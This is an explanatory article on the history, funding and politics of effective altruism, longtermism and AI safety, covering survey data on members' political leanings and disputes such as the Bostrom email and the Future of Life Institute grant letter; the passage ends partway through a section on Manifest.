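# Political divisions in effective altruism and AI safety, and the uptake of longtermist ideas by right-wing tech investors

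## What are effective altruism, AI safety and longtermism?

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Longtermism, which developed within the movement, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, and many of the people in the field come from effective altruism. Both communities lean left in surveys, but some of the best-known people who have praised longtermist ideas are technology billionaires allied with the American right. In September 2026, senior officials of the Trump administration, which several of those billionaires had helped into office, attacked effective altruism by name.

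### Effective altruism

The movement started among philosophers at Oxford. In 2009 Toby Ord, then at Balliol College, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. He was inspired by ethicists such as Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to prevent deaths from poverty. That November, Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and another Oxford philosopher, William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Within a year 64 people had joined, with pledges worth $21 million, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. The movement also began in American finance, where Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had looked for good data on charities and found little. In 2007 they set up GiveWell to do the research full time. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011.

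Effective altruists differ from ordinary philanthropists in that they compare causes before choosing one. They ask how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how much money it already attracts, and how much difference more money would make. Lead poisoning, for example, contributes to around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria or tuberculosis, but until 2024 it drew only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, less than one percent of what either disease received. It also looked solvable, because blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30 percent after the authorities acted against lead in turmeric. These figures come from Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest grant-maker close to the movement, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

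Comparisons of this kind have led effective altruists to three main groups of causes. The oldest is global health, where the charities that GiveWell recommends hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post on Singer's newsletter, gives GiveWell's own estimate that donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. Another is animal welfare, especially on factory farms, where effective altruists work largely by pressing companies to change conditions in their supply chains. The third is catastrophic risk, which covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Catastrophic risk now gets most of the attention but has not had most of the money. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. He says in eNCA's *Under fire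 over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI.

### Longtermism and its three premises

MacAskill recalls that the idea of trying to improve the lives of unknown future people did not move him at first. He proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. Until then, people with longtermist views mostly described themselves as interested in reducing existential risk, one of the goals they drew from those views. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

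MacAskill originally defined longtermism as the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter more than anything else about them. He later softened the definition, partly because he expected far more people to accept the milder claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* gives both versions as he worded them for his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In the weak form, positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, while in the strong form it is *the* key moral priority. Someone who holds only the weak form can consistently keep giving most of her money to bednets. The weak form is close to the working definition that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) adopt in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics.

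*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is the fullest defence of the strong form. It is about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. It argues that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper counts the far future as starting about a hundred years from now. On this view, the good one can do in the near future may still be large, but the good one can do for the far future is many times larger.

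Longtermists usually argue from three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better.

The claim that future people count means that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. Many economic models instead discount future welfare merely because it lies in the future, often by something like 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, a life today counts about 1,700 times as much as a life five hundred years from now. Longtermists reject discounting for time alone, though they can allow people to favour their own children or friends.

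Greaves and MacAskill consider scenarios in which the number of future people differs by many orders of magnitude. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, roughly 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) people are still to come. Settling the solar system would raise the figure to 10<sup>27</sup>, and settling the Milky Way would raise it to 10<sup>36</sup>, or 10<sup>45</sup> if conscious digital minds are possible. The larger futures can dominate the argument even if they are unlikely, because Greaves and MacAskill reason by expected value, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, and dividing the remaining probability differently among smaller futures would barely change the total.

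It is harder to show that anyone can predictably improve the distant future, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill look for conditions that persist once the world has entered them, and extinction is the clearest example. Their benchmark for doing good now is distributing bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If only 10<sup>14</sup> future lives are at stake, and a life that exists because humanity survives counts as much as a life saved today, then $100 spent on preventing extinction would need to lower its probability by 2.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, about one part in four thousand trillion, to do as much good as $100 spent on bednets.

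The argument is attractive because that number is so small, but this is also its weak point. Many people doubt that anyone should stake real money on such tiny probabilities, or that anyone could know them even roughly. Greaves and MacAskill respond to both doubts at length. They argue that their case survives most changes to its moral assumptions, but concede that it may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

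The premises of longtermism alone do not single out any policy. A longtermist might try to prevent extinction, or to improve the values and political institutions that future people will inherit. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that faster economic and technological progress is among the best ways to improve the long-run future, a conclusion that investors can accept much more easily. People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists, because if the risk this century is high enough, the interests of people alive today are sufficient reason to reduce it.

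### From existential risk to AI safety

Some people worried about AI before effective altruism had a name. The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around LessWrong, a blog and forum founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and around related blogs. Its members try to correct their cognitive biases and reason in explicit probabilities, and the community has long overlapped with effective altruism. From the beginning, many members discussed what a machine more intelligent than humans might do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same question at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider public.

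Effective altruists who accepted the argument about extinction then asked which risks were largest and most neglected. Longtermists have mostly named engineered pandemics and AI whose goals conflict with human values. In the early 2010s hardly anyone funded work on the AI problem, so by the movement's own criteria a grant or a career devoted to it could do a lot of good. Open Philanthropy began to fund the field in 2015. In 2017 it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Many effective altruists also went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies building the technology they feared. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attribute this to the belief that AI could both do humanity enormous good and destroy it.

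The two groups have since drifted apart. Olvera (2026) concludes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. She observes that it now has its own training programmes, and that many newcomers join out of concern about AI and its risks rather than because of effective altruism. She relies largely on people she knows and writes as a sympathetic insider, but other evidence also suggests that the two are separating. Robinson says it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had close ties to the movement. People in AI safety also disagree about how great the danger from AI is. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, MacAskill found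 its arguments disappointing.

AI ethics is a separate field from AI safety, with a different history. Its researchers and advocates work on present harms of AI, including bias, surveillance, the abuse of labour and the concentration of power in a few companies. The names are confusing because "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* recounts. By 2023 the two camps were often at odds. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) contrasts people concerned about far-future risks with those alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing.

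A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, adds AI enthusiasts as a third side and describes how any two sides can unite against the other. People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms both think that the enthusiasts play down serious risks. The enthusiasts agree with critics of present harms that talk of extinction is a distraction, and they agree with people who fear extinction that AI is advancing extremely fast. A critic of the technology companies may therefore also oppose longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of longtermism's sharpest opponents, comes from AI ethics. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes longtermism.

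### Who pays

A few very rich people have supplied much of the money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving advises them on their giving. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has for years funded organisations that work on existential risk, particularly from AI. The third major donor was Sam Bankman-Fried. When he was a student, MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", that is, to take a lucrative career and donate the proceeds. He built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor until it went bankrupt in November 2022. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

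The roughly 20,000 people who donate or pledge through Giving What We Can record a little over $80 million in donations a year, according to its *2025 Impact evaluation*. Coefficient Giving committed about twice that, $168 million, to AI safety and security alone in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

### The tech right and the word "appropriation"

"Tech right" is a loose label for technology investors and founders allied with the American right. They include Elon Musk, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. They do not form an organisation or share a common philosophy. Musk and Andreessen both backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, the British magazine New Humanist reported that winter. But Musk had praised MacAskill's book, whereas Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses groups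 with ties to effective altruism of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

Some of effective altruism's harshest critics would not say that right-wing tech investors appropriated longtermism, which would mean they took up the idea for purposes its originators reject. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, writes that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build for themselves. Torres, a former longtermist, told New Humanist that the longtermist worldview "naturally appeals to billionaires" because it excuses them from caring about global poverty and even makes them better people for ignoring it. If these critics are right, the billionaires did not distort longtermism, because it already suited them.

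*How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) accuses Silicon Valley of using effective altruism to launder its reputation, which people can do with an idea they neither follow nor understand.

Torres's point has some force against strong longtermism but much less against the weak form, under which global poverty remains a priority. The point is also about wealth, which is not the same as right-wing politics. Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, has given heavily to Democrats. The word "appropriation" does not fit Sacks at all, since he attacks the people who hold these ideas. It might fit Musk, depending on what he took from longtermism and whether its premises support the conclusions he drew.

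## How do the politics of effective altruists and AI safety researchers differ?

Effective altruists are mostly on the left, and very few are conservative. AI safety researchers also lean left, but by a smaller margin, and about as few of them are conservative. Almost all the evidence comes from surveys that people chose to answer, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

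### Effective altruists

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, runs a regular survey of effective altruists called the EA Survey. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Seventy percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 percent in the centre and 4.5 percent on the right or centre-right. Another 7.3 percent chose "libertarian", which the survey offers as an alternative to a place on the left-right scale.

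The movement appeared slightly further left in 2022 than in 2024. Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022* that 76.6 percent of respondents leaned left and 2.9 percent leaned right, in a sample of 3,567, which was larger than the 2024 sample. The centre-left has grown steadily since the first survey in 2014, and there are fewer libertarians than in the early years. The sharpest recent change is in the share of people who call themselves simply "left", which fell by more than a quarter between 2022 and 2024.

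That fall could have happened because leftists quit the movement, or because they stayed and moved towards the centre. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and one reader of the results suspected that many leftists had quit over the movement's scandals. The suspicion was reasonable, because the sample had shrunk by about 40 percent. To find out, the survey team matched respondents who had given the same email address or used the same account in both years. The table shows where the three largest groups of 2022 stood two years later.

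| View in 2022 | Left in 2024 | Centre-left | Centre | Centre-right or right | Libertarian or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (228 people) | 154 | 61 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Centre-left (292) | 7 | 246 | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Centre (54) | 1 | 1 | 46 | 3 | 3 |

About 27 percent of the people on the left had moved to the centre-left, and very few had moved the other way. Across these three groups, the number on the left fell 29 percent, from 228 to 162, about as much as the left's share fell in the survey as a whole. Of the 520 people who had been on the left or centre-left in 2022, only three had moved to the centre-right and none to the right.

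The survey team saw no sign that leftists were especially likely to drop out. It lost track of 77 percent of them, compared with 73 percent of the centre-left and 74 percent of the centre. This small difference helped reduce leftists' share from 37 percent of everyone who stated a view in 2022 to 34 percent of those the team could trace. Most of the change still has to come from people changing their minds or from newcomers. The team lost track of people on the right most often, with 67 of the 79 respondents who leaned right in 2022 (85 percent) dropping out, but this is weak evidence because the group is so small.

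People the survey loses track of may still be in the movement, since they may have skipped it or used another address. The sample cannot be checked against the whole movement, because no one knows its true make-up. The team suspects less committed effective altruists are less likely to answer.

### Alignment researchers

The best figures on AI safety researchers are in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio is a software company that also works on AI alignment, the technical part of AI safety, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2024, about 125 alignment researchers answered one of its surveys and about 250 effective altruists answered another. The second survey was for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause but did not do technical alignment work, so effective altruists who were also alignment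 researchers belonged in the first group.

About 80 percent of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 55 percent of the alignment researchers. Two of the effective altruists and four of the researchers were conservative. Most of the remaining 45 percent of researchers held a variety of other views, and many wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio says it grouped "somewhat crudely" as "Other".

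AE Studio also used a standard questionnaire to measure three moral attitudes in both groups, which were traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), compassion (including care for the vulnerable and concern for fairness) and liberty (including resistance to government control and support for the right to personal wealth). Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Effective altruists scored significantly higher than AI safety researchers on compassion, and the researchers scored significantly higher on liberty.

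More than 60 percent of the researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, though people who value liberty in this sense might be expected to oppose regulation of AI. When AE Studio tried to predict individual answers to that question from personality and moral attitudes, the liberty score helped most. AE Studio itself wondered how the researchers would feel about a government-enforced pause, but did not ask them.

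Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists and by almost nine to one among the researchers. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. Young men in many countries are less left-wing than young women, so the higher share of men among the researchers may explain some of the political gap. AE Studio compared only the raw percentages, so its results don't show how much of the gap is due to sex.

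Only about a quarter of the effective altruists, the more left-wing group, agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although they had predicted that over 40 percent would. This survey excluded alignment researchers, who would presumably have been more supportive. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio explained that its sample also did not cover people who earn to give or are still choosing a career, whom the EA Survey includes.

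### How solid is the 25-point gap?

If both samples were random, the standard error of the progressive share in each would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is that share and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The standard error measures how much the share would typically vary by chance.

- For the effective altruists this is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 250) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.
- For the researchers it is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 125) = 0.044, or 4.4 points.
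- For the difference between them it is √(0.025² + 0.044²) = 0.051, or 5.1 points.

Multiplying 5.1 by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of 10 points. On this assumption, the true gap is between 15 and 35 points, and chance alone is a very poor explanation for it.

But the samples were not random. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible person who took part. Alignment researchers who never read either forum were unlikely to hear about the survey. The donation may also have attracted some kinds of people more than others. The margin of error does not reflect these possible biases.

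Differences in response rates could explain part of the gap. If 70 percent of all alignment researchers were progressive but the others were about twice as likely to answer, the survey would still have found 55 percent. A difference that large is quite possible. To explain the whole gap, researchers who were not progressive would have to be more than three times as likely to answer as those who were, with no similar bias among the effective altruists. That seems much less likely. The bias could also run the other way, in which case the real gap is larger than 25 points.

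The EA Survey found that 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left in the same year that AE Studio found 80 percent were progressive. Using the EA Survey's figure shrinks the gap between effective altruists and AI safety researchers from 25 percentage points to 15. The two surveys used different terms and covered different people, and neither is obviously the better guide to the movement's politics.

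Political labels such as "left" are hard to interpret, especially in an international movement. Political scientists often treat ideology as a single line from left to right, but Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, call the validity of this treatment uncertain even within the United States. A Dutch reader of Sleegers and Moss found it crazy to hear US Democrats described as left, because in this reader's view they cover everything on the spectrum except the far right. Another reader argued that educated city-dwellers say "left" or "centre-left" mainly to signal which group they belong to. On this account, the movement's real ideology is technocratic liberalism, which a moderate Republican of the 1960s or a British Liberal Democrat could share. This argument has some merit, but as a third reader pointed out, it does not explain why so many respondents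 chose "left" when "centre-left" was available.

### Rationalists

Some alignment researchers came to the field through the rationalist community, so that community's politics may help explain the gap. Many rationalists read Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who regularly surveys his readers. Of the 5,981 people in *ACX Survey Results 2024*, nearly 70 percent placed themselves on the left half of the political scale, and those who identified with LessWrong were slightly further left than the rest.

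Readers who identified as effective altruists were further left still, but 16.4 percent of them were on the right half of the scale, several times the share in the EA Survey. Most of these were only just right of centre, and the blog asked about libertarianism in a separate question, so libertarians had to place themselves on the left or the right. When readers chose a label instead, almost half of the effective altruists picked "liberal", 30.5 percent "social democratic", 15.3 percent "libertarian" and 4 percent "conservative". Survey results on the movement's politics can evidently differ quite a lot depending on the sample and the questions.

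Libertarians are much more common on LessWrong than among effective altruists overall. In a late 2024 survey that only 279 LessWrong users answered, 36.4 percent of those who chose a political label were liberals, 27.5 percent libertarians, 17.8 percent social democrats and 5 percent conservatives. If alignment researchers resemble LessWrong's users more than they resemble other effective altruists, that could explain why AE Studio found them less progressive and found that they value liberty more. This is a guess, because AE Studio recruited on LessWrong and may have reached the researchers who most resemble its users.

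Rationalists disagree about whether they have drifted to the right. Of the 1,090 people who answered the 2011 LessWrong survey, 32.3 percent were libertarians and 2.8 percent were conservatives. By 2024, the libertarian share had fallen slightly and the conservative share had risen, but only 13 respondents that year were conservatives, which is too few to establish a trend.

Few of Alexander's readers view Donald Trump favourably. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025*, which covers 5,975 people, the share who do rose only from 4.3 to 7.4 percent after he won the 2024 election. The blog's comment section may give visitors a different impression of its readers. Alexander describes it as full of people who demand harsher punishments for crime, yet 86 percent of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first offence of shoplifting.

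### Newer evidence, mostly from donations

No later survey has replaced the 2024 figures for effective altruists or alignment researchers. In early 2026 Rethink Priorities was still releasing results from the 2024 EA Survey. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises some of them. LessWrong opened a new census in December 2025, but the site's list of surveys, *Surveys*, has entries up to February 2026 and includes no results from that census.

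Political donations are more recent evidence and show what people will pay for, but they are a poor substitute for a survey because they cover the staff of AI companies in general, and only those with money to give. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, looked at a New York congressional race in which one candidate, the Democrat Alex Bores, supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose, but the biggest donors among the company's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and the groups backing him, siding with workers and executives at Anthropic.

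Brockman and his wife have given far more than their employees. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reports that they gave a total of $50 million to Republican and AI advocacy groups (*AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足*, 2026). An AI company's leaders can thus have very different politics from its staff.

The gifts to Bores don't measure how left-wing the staff are, because he was running against other Democrats in a primary and the donors evidently cared about his position on AI. Other gifts have a similar motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited sums) that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic employees also gave more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while lawmakers there were considering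 AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026).

Not all the donors give to Democrats. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz (2026) found in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republicans. Shultz connects the change with Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the Trump administration. If that is right, Brown's gifts may reflect the company's situation more than his own beliefs.

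### Why are there so few conservatives?

The shortage of conservatives is the most consistent result in all these surveys, and nobody has properly explained it. Readers of Sleegers and Moss have discussed it most fully, and the survey team contributed figures to that discussion.

Age is a weak explanation for the left-wing lean of effective altruists. The average respondent to the 2024 EA Survey was 32, and some readers thought the movement was left-wing because it was young. The survey team replied that about 34 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 were liberal and 23 percent conservative, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Among American effective altruists, 77 percent leaned left and 2.1 percent leaned right, a ratio of about 37 to 1. The explanation is even weaker in light of newer polls. CIRCLE (2026), a Tufts University centre that studies young people's politics, cites polls from 2025 and 2026 in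 which young Americans divide about evenly into liberals, moderates and conservatives.

Education does not explain much of the imbalance either. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, the survey team found 36 percent liberal and 27 percent conservative. Graduates of the most selective universities may be further left, but the team noted that only 18.4 percent of the 2022 respondents had attended one of the world's top 25. In 2024 the figure was almost 30 percent of those who named a university, so selective universities may matter more than the team had thought, but their effect would have to be extremely strong to produce a ratio of 37 to 1.

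Conservatives' lower awareness of effective altruism seems to explain only part of the movement's political imbalance. In an earlier survey by the same team, about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. If this doubles the ratio expected from age alone, from 1.5 to 3 liberals for each conservative, the actual ratio is still about twelve times as high. Young people are also more likely to be Democrats, so the effects of age and awareness overlap, and the unexplained gap is probably larger.

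Liberals must therefore be more likely to join, or to stay, once they know about the movement. Several readers attributed this to moral outlook. Effective altruists care about strangers abroad, animals and future generations, whereas conservatives, on this view, give more weight to family, community and nation. Religion may have a similar effect, because about 80 percent of the 2022 respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and many religious conservatives give through their churches. The low scores for traditionalism in AE Studio's surveys are consistent with these explanations.

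A lack of moral concern for outsiders can hardly explain why so few conservatives work in AI safety. AE Studio found only four among about 125 alignment researchers. Yet one reader observed that a catastrophe caused by AI would kill one's own family and compatriots along with everybody else, so one need not care about distant strangers to want to prevent it. The same reader thought that religious conservatives might be more suspicious than average of AI and big technology companies. A better explanation is that the field recruited from effective altruism and the rationalist community, which already had few conservatives.

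A politically lopsided group can also stay that way without anyone intending it. Many people dislike being the only one of their kind in a group, so a conservative who attends a meeting and finds no others may not return. Right-leaning members who stay may keep their opinions to themselves, which makes the group look even more left-wing than it is. The high rate at which right-leaning respondents dropped out between the two EA Surveys is consistent with this, but it is based on those 79 people.

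A centre-right reader with libertarian views argued that if the movement had as few members of some race or sex as it has conservatives, many effective altruists would suspect discrimination and try to correct it. Instead, the reader said, they tend to explain the shortage of conservatives by saying that liberals are more altruistic or more rational. The comparison is not exact, because people choose their politics partly for the same moral reasons that lead them to choose a cause. But the movement seems to have done little to find out whether discrimination plays a part. Another reader recalled that the Centre for Effective Altruism once asked for suggestions on the subject, but said they had heard nothing more about it.

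The way effective altruism is presented may partly explain why it attracts few conservatives. World Vision, a large Christian charity popular with American evangelicals, invites donors to buy chickens for a poor family, which can eat some of the eggs and sell the rest. One reader noted that this is close to giving the family money but appeals to people who distrust handouts, and suggested sewing Bible verses into bednets if that would persuade evangelicals to pay for them. The survey team proposed experiments that would describe effective altruism to conservatives in different ways, or describe a conference's attendees as either all liberal or politically mixed, and measure how many conservatives want to learn more. If changing the described attendees were enough to attract conservatives, it would be hard to argue that they stay away because they reject the movement's values.

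## What political disputes have divided the effective altruism community?

Effective altruists have quarrelled most bitterly over racism, free speech and their ties to AI companies, and much less over taxes or welfare. Few effective altruists are on the right, so most people on both sides are probably left of centre. They have usually disagreed about how far to tolerate offensive ideas and how much to risk for principle.

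### Liberals, leftists, libertarians and conservatives

The largest strand is liberals who like markets. They would rather tax pollution than ban petrol cars, and rather give poor people cash than food or vouchers. They tend to favour free trade, and would lower rents by letting developers build more homes instead of by building public housing. Olvera points out that the movement supplied the first big funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") campaign for more housing.

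On many of these questions, an American leftist would share effective altruists' goals but disagree about the remedy. The deeper difference is that many leftists see politics as a struggle between groups whose interests conflict, such as landlords and tenants. Effective altruists are more inclined to think that people want similar things but disagree about the facts, so better evidence would bring them together. They are therefore comfortable in think tanks and the civil service but uncomfortable with mass campaigns, whose slogans leave out caveats. They also tend to be liberals in the older sense, who would insist on a fair trial for someone they despised. This account relies on members' descriptions of one another, and surveys have not tested most of it.

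The movement's leftists think this approach does not address the causes of poverty. Socialist critics have long complained that effective altruists ignore solidarity and political organising, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) repeats the objection. Libertarians largely agree with the liberals on housing and trade but trust governments less. Conservatives are too few to form a faction. On free speech, the more important divide is between effective altruists who came through the rationalist community, which prizes discussing taboo subjects, and those who worry more about whom such discussions drive away.

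### Nick Bostrom's email

In January 2023, Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, published the worst of his messages to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list about future technologies. He had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives and decided to publish them first. In a 1996 email, which Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes, he wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear that sentence.

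In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting, said that it did not represent his views "then or now", and said that he had apologised within a day of sending it. But he also asked whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, and said that this was not his field and that he would leave the question to people who knew more. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in ability, and called that inequality a moral travesty.

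Much of the quarrel was about whether Bostrom should have left open the question of a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2023), a think tank in Bostrom's own field, argued that the idea is so harmful and so scientifically dubious that people should generally not entertain it except to push back. One reader, in the forum discussion *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, doubted the apology because Bostrom never explained why he had written the email or what had changed his mind. Others admired him for not pretending to hold a more acceptable opinion. A Nigerian reader living in Britain, commenting on Habiba Banu's critical post *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, said the episode had slightly raised their opinion of him for that reason.

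The Centre for Effective Altruism responded on 12 January with a one-paragraph statement. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023) condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that "all people count equally". The next day Oliver Habryka, who directs Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley non-profit that hosts rationalist and effective altruist events, replied that this was not a core belief of the movement. An archived copy of the thread shows net vote scores of 5 for the statement and 177 for his reply.

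Habryka objected partly on philosophical grounds. He argued that health economists often measure benefits in years of healthy life, which gives more weight to saving a young person than an old one, and that minds very different from ours, such as conscious computer programs, might matter more or less than we do. Other members answered that he had misread the sentence. In the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, counting people equally means that the same improvement in someone's life matters equally whoever gets it. On that reading, a doctor can count two patients equally and still treat a 20-year-old who will gain sixty years before an 80-year-old who will gain eight. This reading seems right, since the Centre had linked to a similar explanation of impartiality. It does not settle his point about artificial minds, which matters for a later dispute.

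He had more success with his objection to what he saw as evasive public relations. A leader of the Centre for Effective Altruism later apologised for the wording in the Centre's thread, explaining that the paragraph had started as a quote for journalists and that posting it to the community was a mistake. The Centre also edited its introduction to effective altruism to make clear that principles such as impartiality are open to revision. Some members of the community still thought the Centre had publicly betrayed a founding figure. Others replied that trust within a movement cannot depend on protecting its leaders from criticism.

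Oxford University, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation, EdCentral reported. According to the extract Bostrom added to his apology, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Some effective altruists had called on him to resign as director, but his *Curriculum Vitae* records that he stayed until the institute closed in April 2024. It does not link the closure to the email.

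### The letter to a far-right foundation

Four days after Bostrom's apology, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo published an investigation of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI and nuclear weapons. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had signed a letter promising $100,000 to a new foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish news site. The site had published Holocaust denial, and before the 2022 election one of its editors had urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

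When Expo first asked about the money, in December 2022, Tegmark replied that the institute had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". After Expo showed him the letter, he stopped answering. The magazine also found that his brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote for the site.

The Future of Life Institute gave its explanation five days after the article. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) says the institute had thought Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-centre paper critical of the establishment, and one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. The institute's grants go through seven steps. This one reached the fourth in August 2022, when the institute told the applicant that it intended to pay. The institute rejected it at the fifth step in November, after further checks found that the site endorsed "ethnopluralism",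 the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. The institute paid nothing, and it says Shapiro would not have received any of the money.

Effective altruists argued mainly about whether to believe the institute's explanation, with no obvious left-right split. Critics on the forum pointed out that the letter said the institute "has approved" the grant and would transfer the money promptly once the foundation was registered. They thought either the letter or the later explanation must be untrue. One reader who had run non-profits said they had always received the money after getting such a letter, and wanted the institute to publish its rejection from November. Defenders thought the institute had meant to pay, then changed its mind after learning more.

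The more plausible explanation is that the institute did not know what kind of site Nya Dagbladet was. Several forum members who looked only at its front page also took it for an ordinary populist site, although others soon found the antisemitic editorials. One of the institute's angriest critics withdrew part of what they had written and accepted that ignorance was the likely cause. Even so, an organisation about to give away $100,000 should have done the search that forum members did in an afternoon. The institute called its vetting "insufficient" and promised to ask unfamiliar applicants for more information about their staff and history.

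The institute had been more combative in its first reply on the forum, pointing out that the Swedish government had given Nya Dagbladet about $30,000. A reader familiar with the system responded that Swedish press subsidies are politically neutral by design. Effective altruists also disagreed about whether their community bore any responsibility for the affair. The institute had always kept some distance from the movement, but it had received money from Open Philanthropy and recruited at effective altruism conferences.

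### Richard Hanania at Manifest

The next dispute involved a guest whose past writing was already known. In June 2024, the forecasting company Manifold held Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The venue was Lighthaven in Berkeley, owned by Habryka's Lightcone. The guests included the political writer Richard Hanania. JSc (2024) recounts in *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* that years earlier, under a pseudonym, Hanania had opposed interracial marriage and cited neo-Nazis. Hanania has since disowned that writing.

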